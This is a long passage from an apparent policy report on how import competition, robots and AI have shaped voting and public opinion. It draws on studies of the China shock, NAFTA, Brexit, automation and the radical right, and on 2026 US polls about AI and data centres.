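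### How the votes moved

Elections are harder to study than jobs because congressional districts cut across commuting zones, and states redrew nearly all of them before the 2012 election. Autor and colleagues therefore divided the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They assigned each piece its commuting zone's exposure to Chinese import competition and left out the change from 2010 to 2012 wherever a boundary had moved.

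They compared a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th, like the two invented towns. In the more exposed place:

- The chance of electing a Republican to the House rose by 11.8 points more between 2002 and 2010.
- Turnout rose by 2.6 points more.
- Campaign money from the most liberal third of donors grew by about 35% more, and from the most conservative third by about 23% more. Money from moderate donors showed no clear difference.
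- Fox News, the conservative channel, gained about five points more of the cable-news audience between 2004 and 2012.

Although exposed districts elected more Republicans, the Republican share of the House vote did not rise there. It may have fallen slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Autor and colleagues explain this by sorting the districts into 129 safe Democratic seats, 124 safe Republican seats and 179 competitive ones. Republicans seem to have lost votes in exposed districts that they still won comfortably, and gained votes in competitive ones, where a few points can decide the result, though the separate estimates are all imprecise. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that exposed districts elected more Republicans.

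Conservative Republicans gained the most. Between 2002 and 2016, their chances of election rose by about 13 percentage points more in districts exposed to Chinese competition. Most of the corresponding losses were among moderate Democrats.

The effect also depended on the race and ethnicity of local residents. In counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In counties where most were not, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats. Republicans gained seats overall because 370 of the 432 districts were majority white. In a 2016 version of the paper, Autor and colleagues found a similar divergence when they sorted districts by party. Exposed districts that Republicans held at the start moved towards conservative Republicans, and those that Democrats held moved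 towards liberal Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data like this raises the risk of finding patterns that are only chance.

Presidential elections are easier to compare, since every county chooses between the same candidates. The effect on them was modest: between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by about one percentage point in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 25th. The gain was only relative, as Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 was slightly lower than George W. Bush's in 2000.

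These results are weaker evidence of a turn towards populists than many accounts suggest. Conservative Republicans are not necessarily populists, and Autor and colleagues' estimate of the effect on the number of members from the Tea Party, the populist movement within the party, was positive but imprecise. Exposure also helped John McCain, a committed free trader, almost as much in 2008 as it helped Trump in 2016. So white voters in exposed places were already moving towards the Republicans before the party had a candidate who promised to undo the trade that had hurt them.

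A possible answer is that local politicians changed their positions on trade before the presidential candidates did. Autor and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that import competition made members of Congress from both parties more likely to vote for protectionist bills. So voters in exposed districts could vote for a Republican who opposed free trade even while the national party supported it.

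### Did the China shock elect Trump?

In a short companion paper, *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) asked how the 2016 election would have gone if Chinese imports had grown less. They estimated that each additional point of exposure raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.67 points. For each county, they multiplied this estimate by the county's exposure and by the imagined reduction in import growth, then moved that share of the two-party vote to Hillary Clinton. The table gives Trump's lead in votes in the three states that decided the election, with a minus sign where Clinton would have led.

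| | Actual result | Shock 10% smaller | Shock 25% smaller | Shock 50% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13,107 | −3,979 | −29,608 | −72,324 |
| Wisconsin | 24,081 | 11,067 | −8,455 | −40,991 |
| Pennsylvania | 73,224 | 52,630 | 21,739 | −29,746 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Autor and colleagues estimate that Clinton would have won in 2016 if imports from China had grown half as much. They call the exercise "extremely restrictive" because it assumes the shock affected only how people voted that November. Without the shock, Republicans might have nominated someone else, and the makeup of the House might have been different. They see little reason to think the exercise overstates the effect.

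There are two reasons for more caution. The estimate is 1.67, but the data are consistent with values from about 0.3 to 3.0. If the true figure were below about 1.2, Trump would still have won Pennsylvania, and the presidency, with half the growth in imports. The election was also so close that many other things could have changed the result. Clinton would have won if Trump had lost a little over half a point in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and a campaign visit or a news story might have had that large an effect.

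### NAFTA, Brexit and Western Europe

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States, Mexico and Canada from 1994, had a similar effect, and its political link is more direct. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), by Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, compares US counties by how much their jobs in 1990 depended on industries that the deal opened to Mexican competition. Employment in the most vulnerable counties fell by roughly 5 to 8% relative to the least vulnerable.

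These counties had been more Democratic than most. They began to turn away from the party in the mid-1990s, when President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, pushed the agreement through, and by 2000 most of their votes in House elections went to Republicans. Using a survey that interviewed the same people between 1992 and 1994, the study also found that those who wanted protection from imports were more likely to move towards the Republicans during the debate over the deal, before most of the job losses. The shift was larger among white people, especially men and those without a degree, and among people with conservative views on social questions. Voters seem to have reacted to the policy and the party responsible for it, as well as to the job losses.

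In Britain, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum (*Global Competition and Brexit*, 2018). They measured exposure in much the same way as Autor and colleagues, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the Leave vote by about two percentage points. Leave won with 51.9%, so this effect could have been decisive, though the same cautions apply as for Michigan. The effect did not depend much on a person's own job. Pensioners and service workers, whom imports did not threaten directly, also voted Leave more often in exposed regions.

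*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) covers elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Regions with a larger import shock moved towards nationalist parties and towards the right in general. A one-standard-deviation increase in the shock added about 1.7 percentage points to the radical right's vote share, which averaged about 5% at the time. The European results are closer to populism in the strict sense than the American ones, because many of these parties ran against the established parties and not within them.

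### How much of the populist vote does it explain?

Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that many people overstate the role of economic shocks. A shock can decide a close election and still explain only a small part of the winner's support.

Chinese import penetration rose by an average of 1.18 points between 2000 and 2014. Autor and colleagues estimate that each point added 1.67 points to the Republican share of the vote, which makes about two points in total. Trump won almost 49% of the two-party vote in 2016, so even on this estimate, Chinese competition accounts for about one Trump voter in 25. Most of the others would have voted for any Republican. Margalit also points out that other grievances can make people dissatisfied with the economy. Someone who is angry about immigration may tell a pollster that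 the economy is doing badly.

Gábor Scheiring and colleagues found more support for an economic explanation in *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (2024), which pooled 36 studies of whether economic insecurity causes populism. Trade was only one of the sources of insecurity in these studies. All 36 found a significant effect, and a recurring estimate was that insecurity explained about a third of recent surges in populism. Scheiring and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than null ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimated effect but did not eliminate it.

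Economic insecurity can explain a third of a populist surge but only a small part of the total populist vote. Suppose that a populist party rises from 10% to 16% of the vote and that economic insecurity causes a third of the rise, or two points. Those two points are only an eighth of the party's support. Margalit is right that such a party would exist without any economic shock, and Scheiring and colleagues are right that it would be noticeably smaller. The change matters more than the total to a government that wants to know whether its policies will lose it an election.

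### Status, immigration and race

A different objection is that voters were defending their place in society and that their incomes mattered little. Diana Mutz, a political scientist, interviewed the same Americans before the 2012 and 2016 elections. In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Mutz reported that people whose own finances had worsened were no more likely than others to switch to Trump. Better predictors were the beliefs that white people, Christians or men suffered more discrimination than minorities, and that the United States was losing its dominance in the world.

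The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data and replied that they cannot separate the effect of threatened status from that of material interest. Mutz counted hostility to trade and fear of China as signs of threatened status, but a machinist whose factory competes with Chinese ones may hold the same views out of worry about their job or wages.

Mutz's findings also conflict less with the research on places than they seem to. People can react to what happens to their town even if their own income is safe, as the pensioners in British regions apparently did. A good factory job provided status as well as money, particularly for men without a degree, and men who lose such jobs to imports may mainly feel a loss of status. In that case the economic shock affects votes partly through status threat, so evidence that status threat matters does not rule out the shock as a cause.

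The effects of immigration are also hard to separate from those of trade. Colantone and Stanig found that neither the number of immigrants in a British region nor the number of recent arrivals predicted support for Leave, except for immigrants from the newer member states of the European Union. In the United States, places exposed to Chinese competition drew many immigrants after 2010, because rents were low and growing numbers of retired people needed care. The workers who had been there longest saw factory jobs disappear and newcomers arrive within about ten years, and many probably connected the two. Researchers who control for immigration in such places therefore remove part of the effect of trade, but if they ignore it, they may attribute a reaction to immigrants to trade.

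The strongest argument against a purely economic account is that the same shock moved white-majority counties towards conservative Republicans and other counties towards liberal Democrats. If only lost income mattered, both should have moved in the same direction. Autor and colleagues discuss several explanations. People may compete for scarce public money and back the politicians they expect to favour their own group. A loss may lead people to think of themselves less as workers and more as members of a nation or an ethnic group, and so ask for protection from foreigners instead of higher taxes on the rich. Politicians may also stir up such divisions to get their supporters to vote. Autor and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

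On this evidence, imports helped to determine where politics changed, while identity, and the politicians who appealed to it, helped to determine the direction.

### Doubts about the method

Even if the cause is economic, the method has limits. All the estimates compare places with one another, so they miss any effect that imports from China had equally on every county, for example through national news or cheaper goods. *Places versus people* acknowledges this. Adding up the local losses therefore doesn't give the effect of trade on the whole country. The counterfactual for 2016 is open to the same objection, because it treats a difference between counties as if it were the effect on each of them. *You Autor Know*, from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that critics of trade have widely misunderstood the research.

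There is a technical debate about the measure of exposure, which combines the growth of Chinese imports in each industry with the local mix of industries. At least one of the two must be unrelated to other causes of change. A town that made cheap clothing in 1990, for example, may have been declining for other reasons. Autor and colleagues rely on import growth being unrelated to such trends, since it varied greatly between industries. If they are right, later exposure should not predict changes in jobs from before the shock, and in most tests it did not.

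The margins of error may also be too small, because towns with similar industries tend to have similar fortunes and so are not independent pieces of evidence. Other economists have shown that the usual calculations can make results of this kind look more certain than they are. This matters little for lost factory jobs, where the effects are large, but it matters more for votes, where several of the main results, including those for presidential elections and for conservative Republicans, only just pass a lenient test of statistical significance.

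Results can also depend on the years and the measure. A 2016 paper by Yi Che and colleagues found that counties more exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats in House elections and, in one estimate, in presidential ones. Autor and colleagues reply that the presidential estimate covers 1992 to 2008, an earlier period than theirs, and combines elections with and without a president seeking re-election. The House results are easier to reconcile, since their own study found no Republican gain in House votes. The disagreement suggests that exposed voters had no fixed loyalty to the right, and that for several years some may have looked to Democrats for protection.

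Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive", which seems fair for the United States. The NAFTA, British and European studies strengthen the case for a real effect because their results point in the same direction across different countries, periods and parties. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Gains for most people did not prevent the reaction

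By most estimates, trade with China made the United States richer. Hanson told Brookings that *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, which it published, does not dispute that free trade raises national output. Consumers also paid less for clothes, furniture and electronics. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the same research, reports that only 6.3% of Americans had a net loss in real income once these lower prices are counted. A government that judged the policy by national output, or even by the number of people who gained, would have called it a success.

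But the gains from lower prices were small for each household, and few people vote on the basis of such savings, while the losses were large and concentrated in particular places. Germany did better than the United States because strong growth in its exports to China offset many of the lost jobs. Yet the far right gained more in German regions exposed to imports from low-wage countries. National success does not seem to reassure people in places that do not share in it.

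The reaction then changed national policy. In 2016 candidates from both parties blamed China for America's economic troubles. Trump imposed tariffs in 2018, and his successor, Joe Biden, kept most of them. No president since has returned to the trade policy of the 1990s. Autor and colleagues report that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised prices and did not bring the promised factory jobs, but that people in the places they protected became more likely to support Trump in 2020. Voters may therefore reward a government for taking their side even when its policy fails, which would make a failed policy hard to withdraw.

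The episode supports the backlash argument's claims that concentrated losses can change how people vote and that votes can reverse a national policy. It gives less support to the claim that a backlash must weaken a country. The United States lost some of the benefits of trade, but it remained the leader in software and AI, which the new trade policy did little to restrain.

The effect on elections was delayed, which makes it harder to be confident that people have accepted a change. Imports from China grew fastest between 2001 and 2007. In the House elections of 2004, 2006 and 2008, exposure to these imports had no detectable effect on which party won, and the Republican gains appeared only in 2010. An official who looked at the results in 2008, seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization, could have concluded that exposed towns had adjusted. But by 2008 about four fifths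 of the eventual effect on Fox News's audience had appeared, and donors in exposed districts were already giving more to candidates at both ends of the political spectrum.

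## Do people react to machines as they react to foreign competition?

Robots and Chinese imports replaced factory workers in America and Europe during the same years, so researchers can compare their political effects. People who expect AI to repeat the political history of the China shock assume that voters react to machines much as they react to foreign competitors, which the evidence only partly supports. Workers and regions exposed to robots moved towards the populist right. But workers at risk from machines have tended to want protection from foreigners, and in surveys people tolerate AI better than offshoring.

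### Robots and votes

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Trump win in 2016. They measured local exposure to robots much as Autor and colleagues had measured exposure to imports. After accounting for trade and offshoring, they found significantly higher support for Trump in the more exposed places.

Frey and colleagues then recalculated the 2016 election with fewer robots. Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had been 10% lower, according to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). If robots had barely increased in the years before the vote, she would also have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260. Autor and colleagues' calculation for Chinese imports also ended in a Clinton win, but both results need caution because the election was very close. Robots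 are also most common in car-making, which is concentrated around Michigan, so the robot estimate may include other reasons why that region turned to Trump. Frey and colleagues ask readers to interpret their findings with care.

Colantone and Stanig followed their work on imports with a study of robots. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, using district election results, surveys of how individuals voted, and scores for each party's ideology. Regions and people more exposed to robots gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

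Measuring an individual's exposure is harder than measuring a region's. A car worker who lost a job to a robot may now drive a delivery van, and a researcher who looked only at the current job would count that person as unexposed. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this by estimating how likely each person would have been to hold each job in the labour market before robots arrived. They combined those probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each job and the pace at which robots spread in that country and year.

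For example, suppose one person would have had a 40% chance of being a machine operator (score 0.8) and a 60% chance of being a shop assistant (score 0.3). That person's vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.5. A second person, with a 5% chance of being a machine operator and a 95% chance of being a teacher (score 0.1), has a vulnerability of about 0.14. If robots spread twice as fast in one country as in another, both people's exposure is twice as high there.

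People more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more, even after Anelli and colleagues allowed for hostility to immigrants, threatened status, traditional cultural views and globalisation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, they describe automation as one of several causes of the change in support.

However, many people gain from new technology at work, and they also vote. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), by Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, follows British workers from 1997 to 2017 and matches them with their industries' investment in computers and communications equipment. Workers with middling or high levels of education benefited financially as their industries became more digital. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government.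 If AI mostly makes people better at their jobs, it could therefore strengthen the political status quo.

The first research on AI and actual votes points to a similar effect. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) used millions of American job advertisements to measure each county's demand for AI workers relative to its number of unemployed people. Where this measure rose by one standard deviation, equivalent to an increase of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies for AI jobs, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024. The effect was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds.

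Antoniades and colleagues think moderates rewarded the party in power for a healthy local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who lean left. Because a Democrat was president, they cannot easily separate a reward for the left from a reward for the incumbent. A shift of 3.4 points is also large for such a small change in hiring, so places with more AI jobs may have been moving towards the Democrats partly for other reasons, although the result held after controlling for robots, imports and the pandemic. They measured where firms were hiring people to work on AI, so their result does not show how a town votes after AI has taken its jobs.

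### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

Robots seem to have changed how people vote without becoming a political issue themselves. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021) suggests that this is because people harmed by automation tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad much more than machines. Wu used a 2016 American election survey to compare people by how easily computers could do their jobs. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration, even when their jobs were no more exposed to imports or offshoring than other people's. The link between automation risk and attitudes to outsourcing was too weak to be sure of.

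These are correlations, and people in jobs that are easy to automate may dislike trade and immigration for reasons the survey did not capture. But Wu has also tested the idea in an experiment. When Americans read that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became markedly more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade, while almost nobody wanted to slow the technology. The political scientist Beatrice Magistro and colleagues describe these results in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, which has the same title as McGuire's.

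They also explain why politicians might encourage the mistake. A government can often deport people without passing a new law, but a retraining programme needs legislation and money. It can also count the people it has deported and the tariff revenue it has raised. And it is easier to be angry at foreigners than at technological progress. Deportations and tariffs may make the problem worse, because a shortage of immigrant workers raises wages and tariffs raise firms' costs, and both give firms more reason to automate.

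Campaigning against machines also appears to win less support. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Sophie Borwein and colleagues that voters rewarded candidates less for promising to protect workers from automation or AI than for promising to protect them from offshoring. Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why anger over automation and trade turned into support for the right. Unions can tell their members that their quarrel is with the employer.

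People do regard automation as something a government can act on when they know it caused job losses. McGill University describes an experiment led by the political scientist Leonardo Baccini, in which 3,500 Americans read short accounts of 1,000 people losing their jobs to automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. They expected politicians to step in when the cause was automation or offshoring, but not when it was bankruptcy. In real life, though, workers who lose their jobs often have to guess the cause.

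Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that the Parti Québécois, which wants independence for Quebec, has proposed using automation and robots in place of immigrant labour. They think the Republican Party could adopt the same idea.

Wu's results support Shapiro's suggestion that voters who lose work to AI might blame foreigners and leave the AI companies alone. The country might then keep its technological lead, but its policies would still change abruptly, and the people who had lost work would be no better off.

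### Experiments that set AI against offshoring

Evidence on how people will react to AI in particular comes mostly from surveys. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison with trade. It surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, using 81 scenarios in which a company or industry adopted AI or moved work abroad, with different effects on prices and on several kinds of job. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, cut factory jobs by a quarter and increased data science jobs by a quarter. Each person saw four scenarios, all about AI or all about offshoring, so any difference between the groups should reflect the cause of the change and not its results.

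People preferred AI to offshoring when the two had the same effects, and this preference was clearest among Democrats. People also cared about prices at least as much as about jobs. But support for AI fell when it led to job losses, especially among Republicans.

The *Foreign Affairs* article reports respondents' average support for several government policies, on a scale from one (strongly oppose) to five (strongly support). Retraining averaged about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Magistro and colleagues write that people in every party ranked retraining first, but in their own figures Republicans rated immigration restrictions (4.0) higher than retraining, and trade restrictions (3.5) roughly equal to it.

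Borwein and colleagues used the survey to study what people believe AI does. Their paper, which first appeared as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, draws on answers from 6,056 people about whether AI would raise or lower prices, improve products, and replace workers or help them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. Caltech lists four groups: complementers, who see AI as a tool that makes workers better; substituters, who think it replaces them; sceptics, who doubt its promised effects; and the uncertain.

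Magistro and colleagues reported in 2024 that substituters slightly outnumbered complementers. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, complementers favour retraining, education and social insurance, while substituters favour immigration restrictions and taxes on firms that replace people with robots. Substituters lean towards the Republicans and complementers towards the Democrats, so Borwein and colleagues expect that politicians could easily turn these beliefs into a partisan dispute.

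The two papers draw on a single survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, adds that attitudes could change as people gain experience with AI, and that Canadians and Americans live in similar economies. The partisan pattern may also be out of date, because in 2023 a Democrat was president and the Republicans had not yet tied themselves to the AI industry.

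### Can politicians mobilise people against AI?

Battiston and colleagues tested what happens when politicians do raise the issue. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. One group read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would bring growth and jobs, another read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen conditions, a third read a balanced mixture, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered policy questions and could choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

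Even in the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene, although only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction. The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of those signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement reduced people's willingness to sign any petition by about three percentage points.

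Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation and polarisation, which helps explain why parties have been slow to take it up, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The pessimistic statement, the one a politician leading a backlash would use, had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign. The statements also increased polarisation in some groups a populist might want to reach, including people over 65 and those whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

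A second possibility is that people who expect AI to take jobs will withdraw from politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* links the belief that AI replaces labour to less faith in democracy and less political involvement, based on a survey of 37,097 people in 38 European countries. This fits Mazarr's fear that a country could weaken without any protest.

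How people learn about AI also affects the policies they want. In an experiment with 1,041 participants, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had a group of British adults try generative AI. Those who tried it liked it more and felt no greater risk to their own jobs, but they moved to the left on social policy, apparently out of concern for other people. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. These workers became more supportive of regulating AI and taxing automation, but not of ordinary redistribution. In both experiments, people wanted government action other than protection from foreigners.

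### What people would lose besides pay

Factory towns lost more than wages to trade, and other workers could lose more than wages to AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among those in work, a third valued the work itself most, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of others, and 17% the status. The shares were similar at different income levels and in manual and office jobs. They differed more between countries. Pay and benefits came first for 38% of the Americans and 19% of the Danes.

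Jacobs expresses the value of a job beyond its pay in a formula for the smallest guaranteed income that would persuade someone to quit:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

Here M is the person's pay, N_W is the meaning, company and standing the job provides, N_NW is how much of these the person would have without the job, and α is the value the person puts on an extra unit of money. Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and values the extra meaning, company and standing from the job at $10,000 a year. The nurse would need $60,000 a year to leave, or 120% of the salary. If a government replaced only the salary, the nurse would be worse off.

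About a fifth of workers gave answers of this kind and said they would stay even if offered 120% of their pay, but most would leave for their full salary or less. The median amount they wanted was 70% of pay among people who work mainly for money, 80% among those who value the work itself, and 60% among those who care most about status. Many in the status group would use the income to start a business or look for another job. Most people seem willing to give up some pay for their freedom, and the formula does not count that freedom separately. Someone who would gladly take the money and leave might still resent being dismissed.

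The political results suggest two kinds of reaction. People who work mainly for money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most in favor of redistribution. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the feeling that the system is rigged rose most among those who valued work for other reasons. Jacobs thinks this could explain why welfare payments have not stopped displaced workers from turning to the populist right. The survey cannot establish the cause, since a pessimistic person may expect the worst of both AI and politics. The Indian sample is also mostly urban graduates, and Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the research.

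### How parties have taken up AI and work

Voters can only choose among the positions that parties offer. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model identified relevant speeches with 97.8% accuracy on a sample that a researcher had coded by hand. It also recorded whether each speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it.

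| Response | Examples | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

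The political right, which gained votes in places exposed to imports and robots, is not campaigning against AI in these parliaments. In each of the radical-right, conservative and liberal party families, at least 80% of the speeches that took a clear view described AI as an opportunity, and about a third described it as a threat (a speech could do both). Radical-left speakers called it a threat about nine times in ten and mostly proposed regulation. Greens leaned towards seeing AI as a threat but split evenly between regulating and promoting it. Social democrats saw both threat and opportunity but mostly favoured adoption. Parties in government were more enthusiastic than parties in opposition.

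Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the radical right finds it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workers' rights. If so, the idea of an AI race may discourage these parties from opposing AI. A party that wants its nation to win the race would find it hard to call AI a threat, but it could still blame immigrants for job losses.

Even the demand for regulation is less about jobs than it appears. In an exploratory breakdown of the speeches on regulation, 36% concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and 27% concerned safeguards against job loss. Protection from displacement therefore made up only about 6% of all responses mentioned.

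AI is still a small but growing topic in parliament. The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18% to 34%. Parliamentary speeches are an imperfect guide to where a backlash might start. Chueri and Törnberg used debates in lower houses only, which excludes the US Senate and so Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known critics of AI. The study also leaves out protest movements and town councils.

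### Where the likeness to trade fails

The most obvious difference is the lack of a foreign culprit. The AI that replaces an American clerk will usually come from an American company, so a tariff would not help. Wu's research shows that people may blame foreigners anyway, but politicians have to work harder to connect foreigners to the job losses. In countries that buy their AI from the United States or China, the culprit would be foreign, and the politics might look more like those of trade.

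The owners of AI companies are also far better known than the owners of foreign factories. Few Americans could have named the owner of a Chinese furniture factory, but many know Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. A column in Newsday argues that such people have made themselves targets by being rich, warning of dire consequences and carrying on regardless. It quotes Altman as saying that some kinds of jobs could be "totally, totally gone". Populists on both the left and the right can appeal to anger at a few wealthy people.

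AI also threatens people with more education. The Financial Times opinion article *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* argues that workers who lost their jobs to NAFTA or the China shock suffered a second time because they lacked the professional networks and media experience to get noticed. Suburban professionals have both, so they could organise faster. There is some evidence that insecurity changes their politics. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* reports that graduates who feel threatened by technology have different party preferences from those who do not, and links the feeling to support for right-wing populists.

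Educated workers do not appear to feel this way as a group yet, however. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports that four in ten American workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. A backlash led by professionals would require many of these higher earners to change their minds.

Cheaper services might soften the reaction, since respondents in the AI and offshoring experiment cared so much about prices. But Chinese imports also made clothes and furniture cheaper, and this did little to win votes for free trade. The experiment showed respondents the price cut alongside the job losses, and in one scenario the cut was 50%. Outside the experiment, people seldom know how much of a lower bill is due to AI, and cheaper services will not console an office worker who has lost their salary.

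The companies that automate also stay in the country and prosper, whereas imports ruined whole industrial districts. Colantone told Bocconi University that the firms adopting robots are dynamic and successful, so they produce resources that could, at least in principle, pay for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies. When a furniture factory closes, the government loses the taxes it paid, but it can still tax an insurance company that replaces half its clerks, provided the profits stay where the government can tax them.

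### From survey answers to votes

A weakness of all the experiments is that respondents are told what caused the change. Someone who reads that AI has eliminated customer service jobs does not have to decide whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a bad manager. Antoniades and colleagues cite work by Stephen Chaudoin and Michael-David Mangini showing that such framing heavily shapes the answers. They also mention Andrew Yang, who centred his 2020 presidential campaign on job losses from technology and attracted little support. He ran before most people had used a chatbot, so his result is weak evidence about how such a campaign would do now.

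The effects of reading a statement also fade. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. An election campaign repeats its message for months, and opponents answer it, so we can learn little from a single reading about the effects of repetition or rebuttal. Voters also choose between candidates who differ on abortion, taxes and immigration as well as AI, so a person can want strict rules for AI and still vote for a party that opposes them.

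Experiments may also understate how people will react in the future. Magistro and colleagues questioned people in late 2023, and Battiston and colleagues in late 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now and few respondents knew anyone who had lost a job to it. Reading a paragraph on a screen is also different from seeing a large local employer close its offices, hearing neighbours and shopkeepers discuss the cause, and reading about it in the local newspaper.

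## Is a backlash already slowing AI in the United States?

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 asked people to imagine what AI might do. By 2026 Americans were voting on real data centres, and they opposed them in nearly every local ballot. States and towns have begun to restrict construction, and the president's party has lost Congress for reasons that may include AI. But the computing power behind AI has kept growing fast, and shortages of electricity and equipment seem to limit that growth more than voters do.

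### Opinion turned against data centres faster than against AI

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since.

More recently, fear for jobs has grown. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* The youngest adults were the most pessimistic, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Greater familiarity does not explain the change, since 45% felt they knew a great deal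 or a good amount about AI, against 47% in 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

The next table gives the main 2026 poll questions in shortened form. The Quinnipiac figure on harm comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the Pew figure on pace from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the Gallup figure from Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026).

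| Question | Pollster, month | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | Pew, June | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% both equally |
| Will AI lead to more or fewer American jobs over 20 years? | Pew, June | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Pew, February | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | AP-NORC, October | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
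| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac, March (Bloomberg Government) | 55% more harm |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
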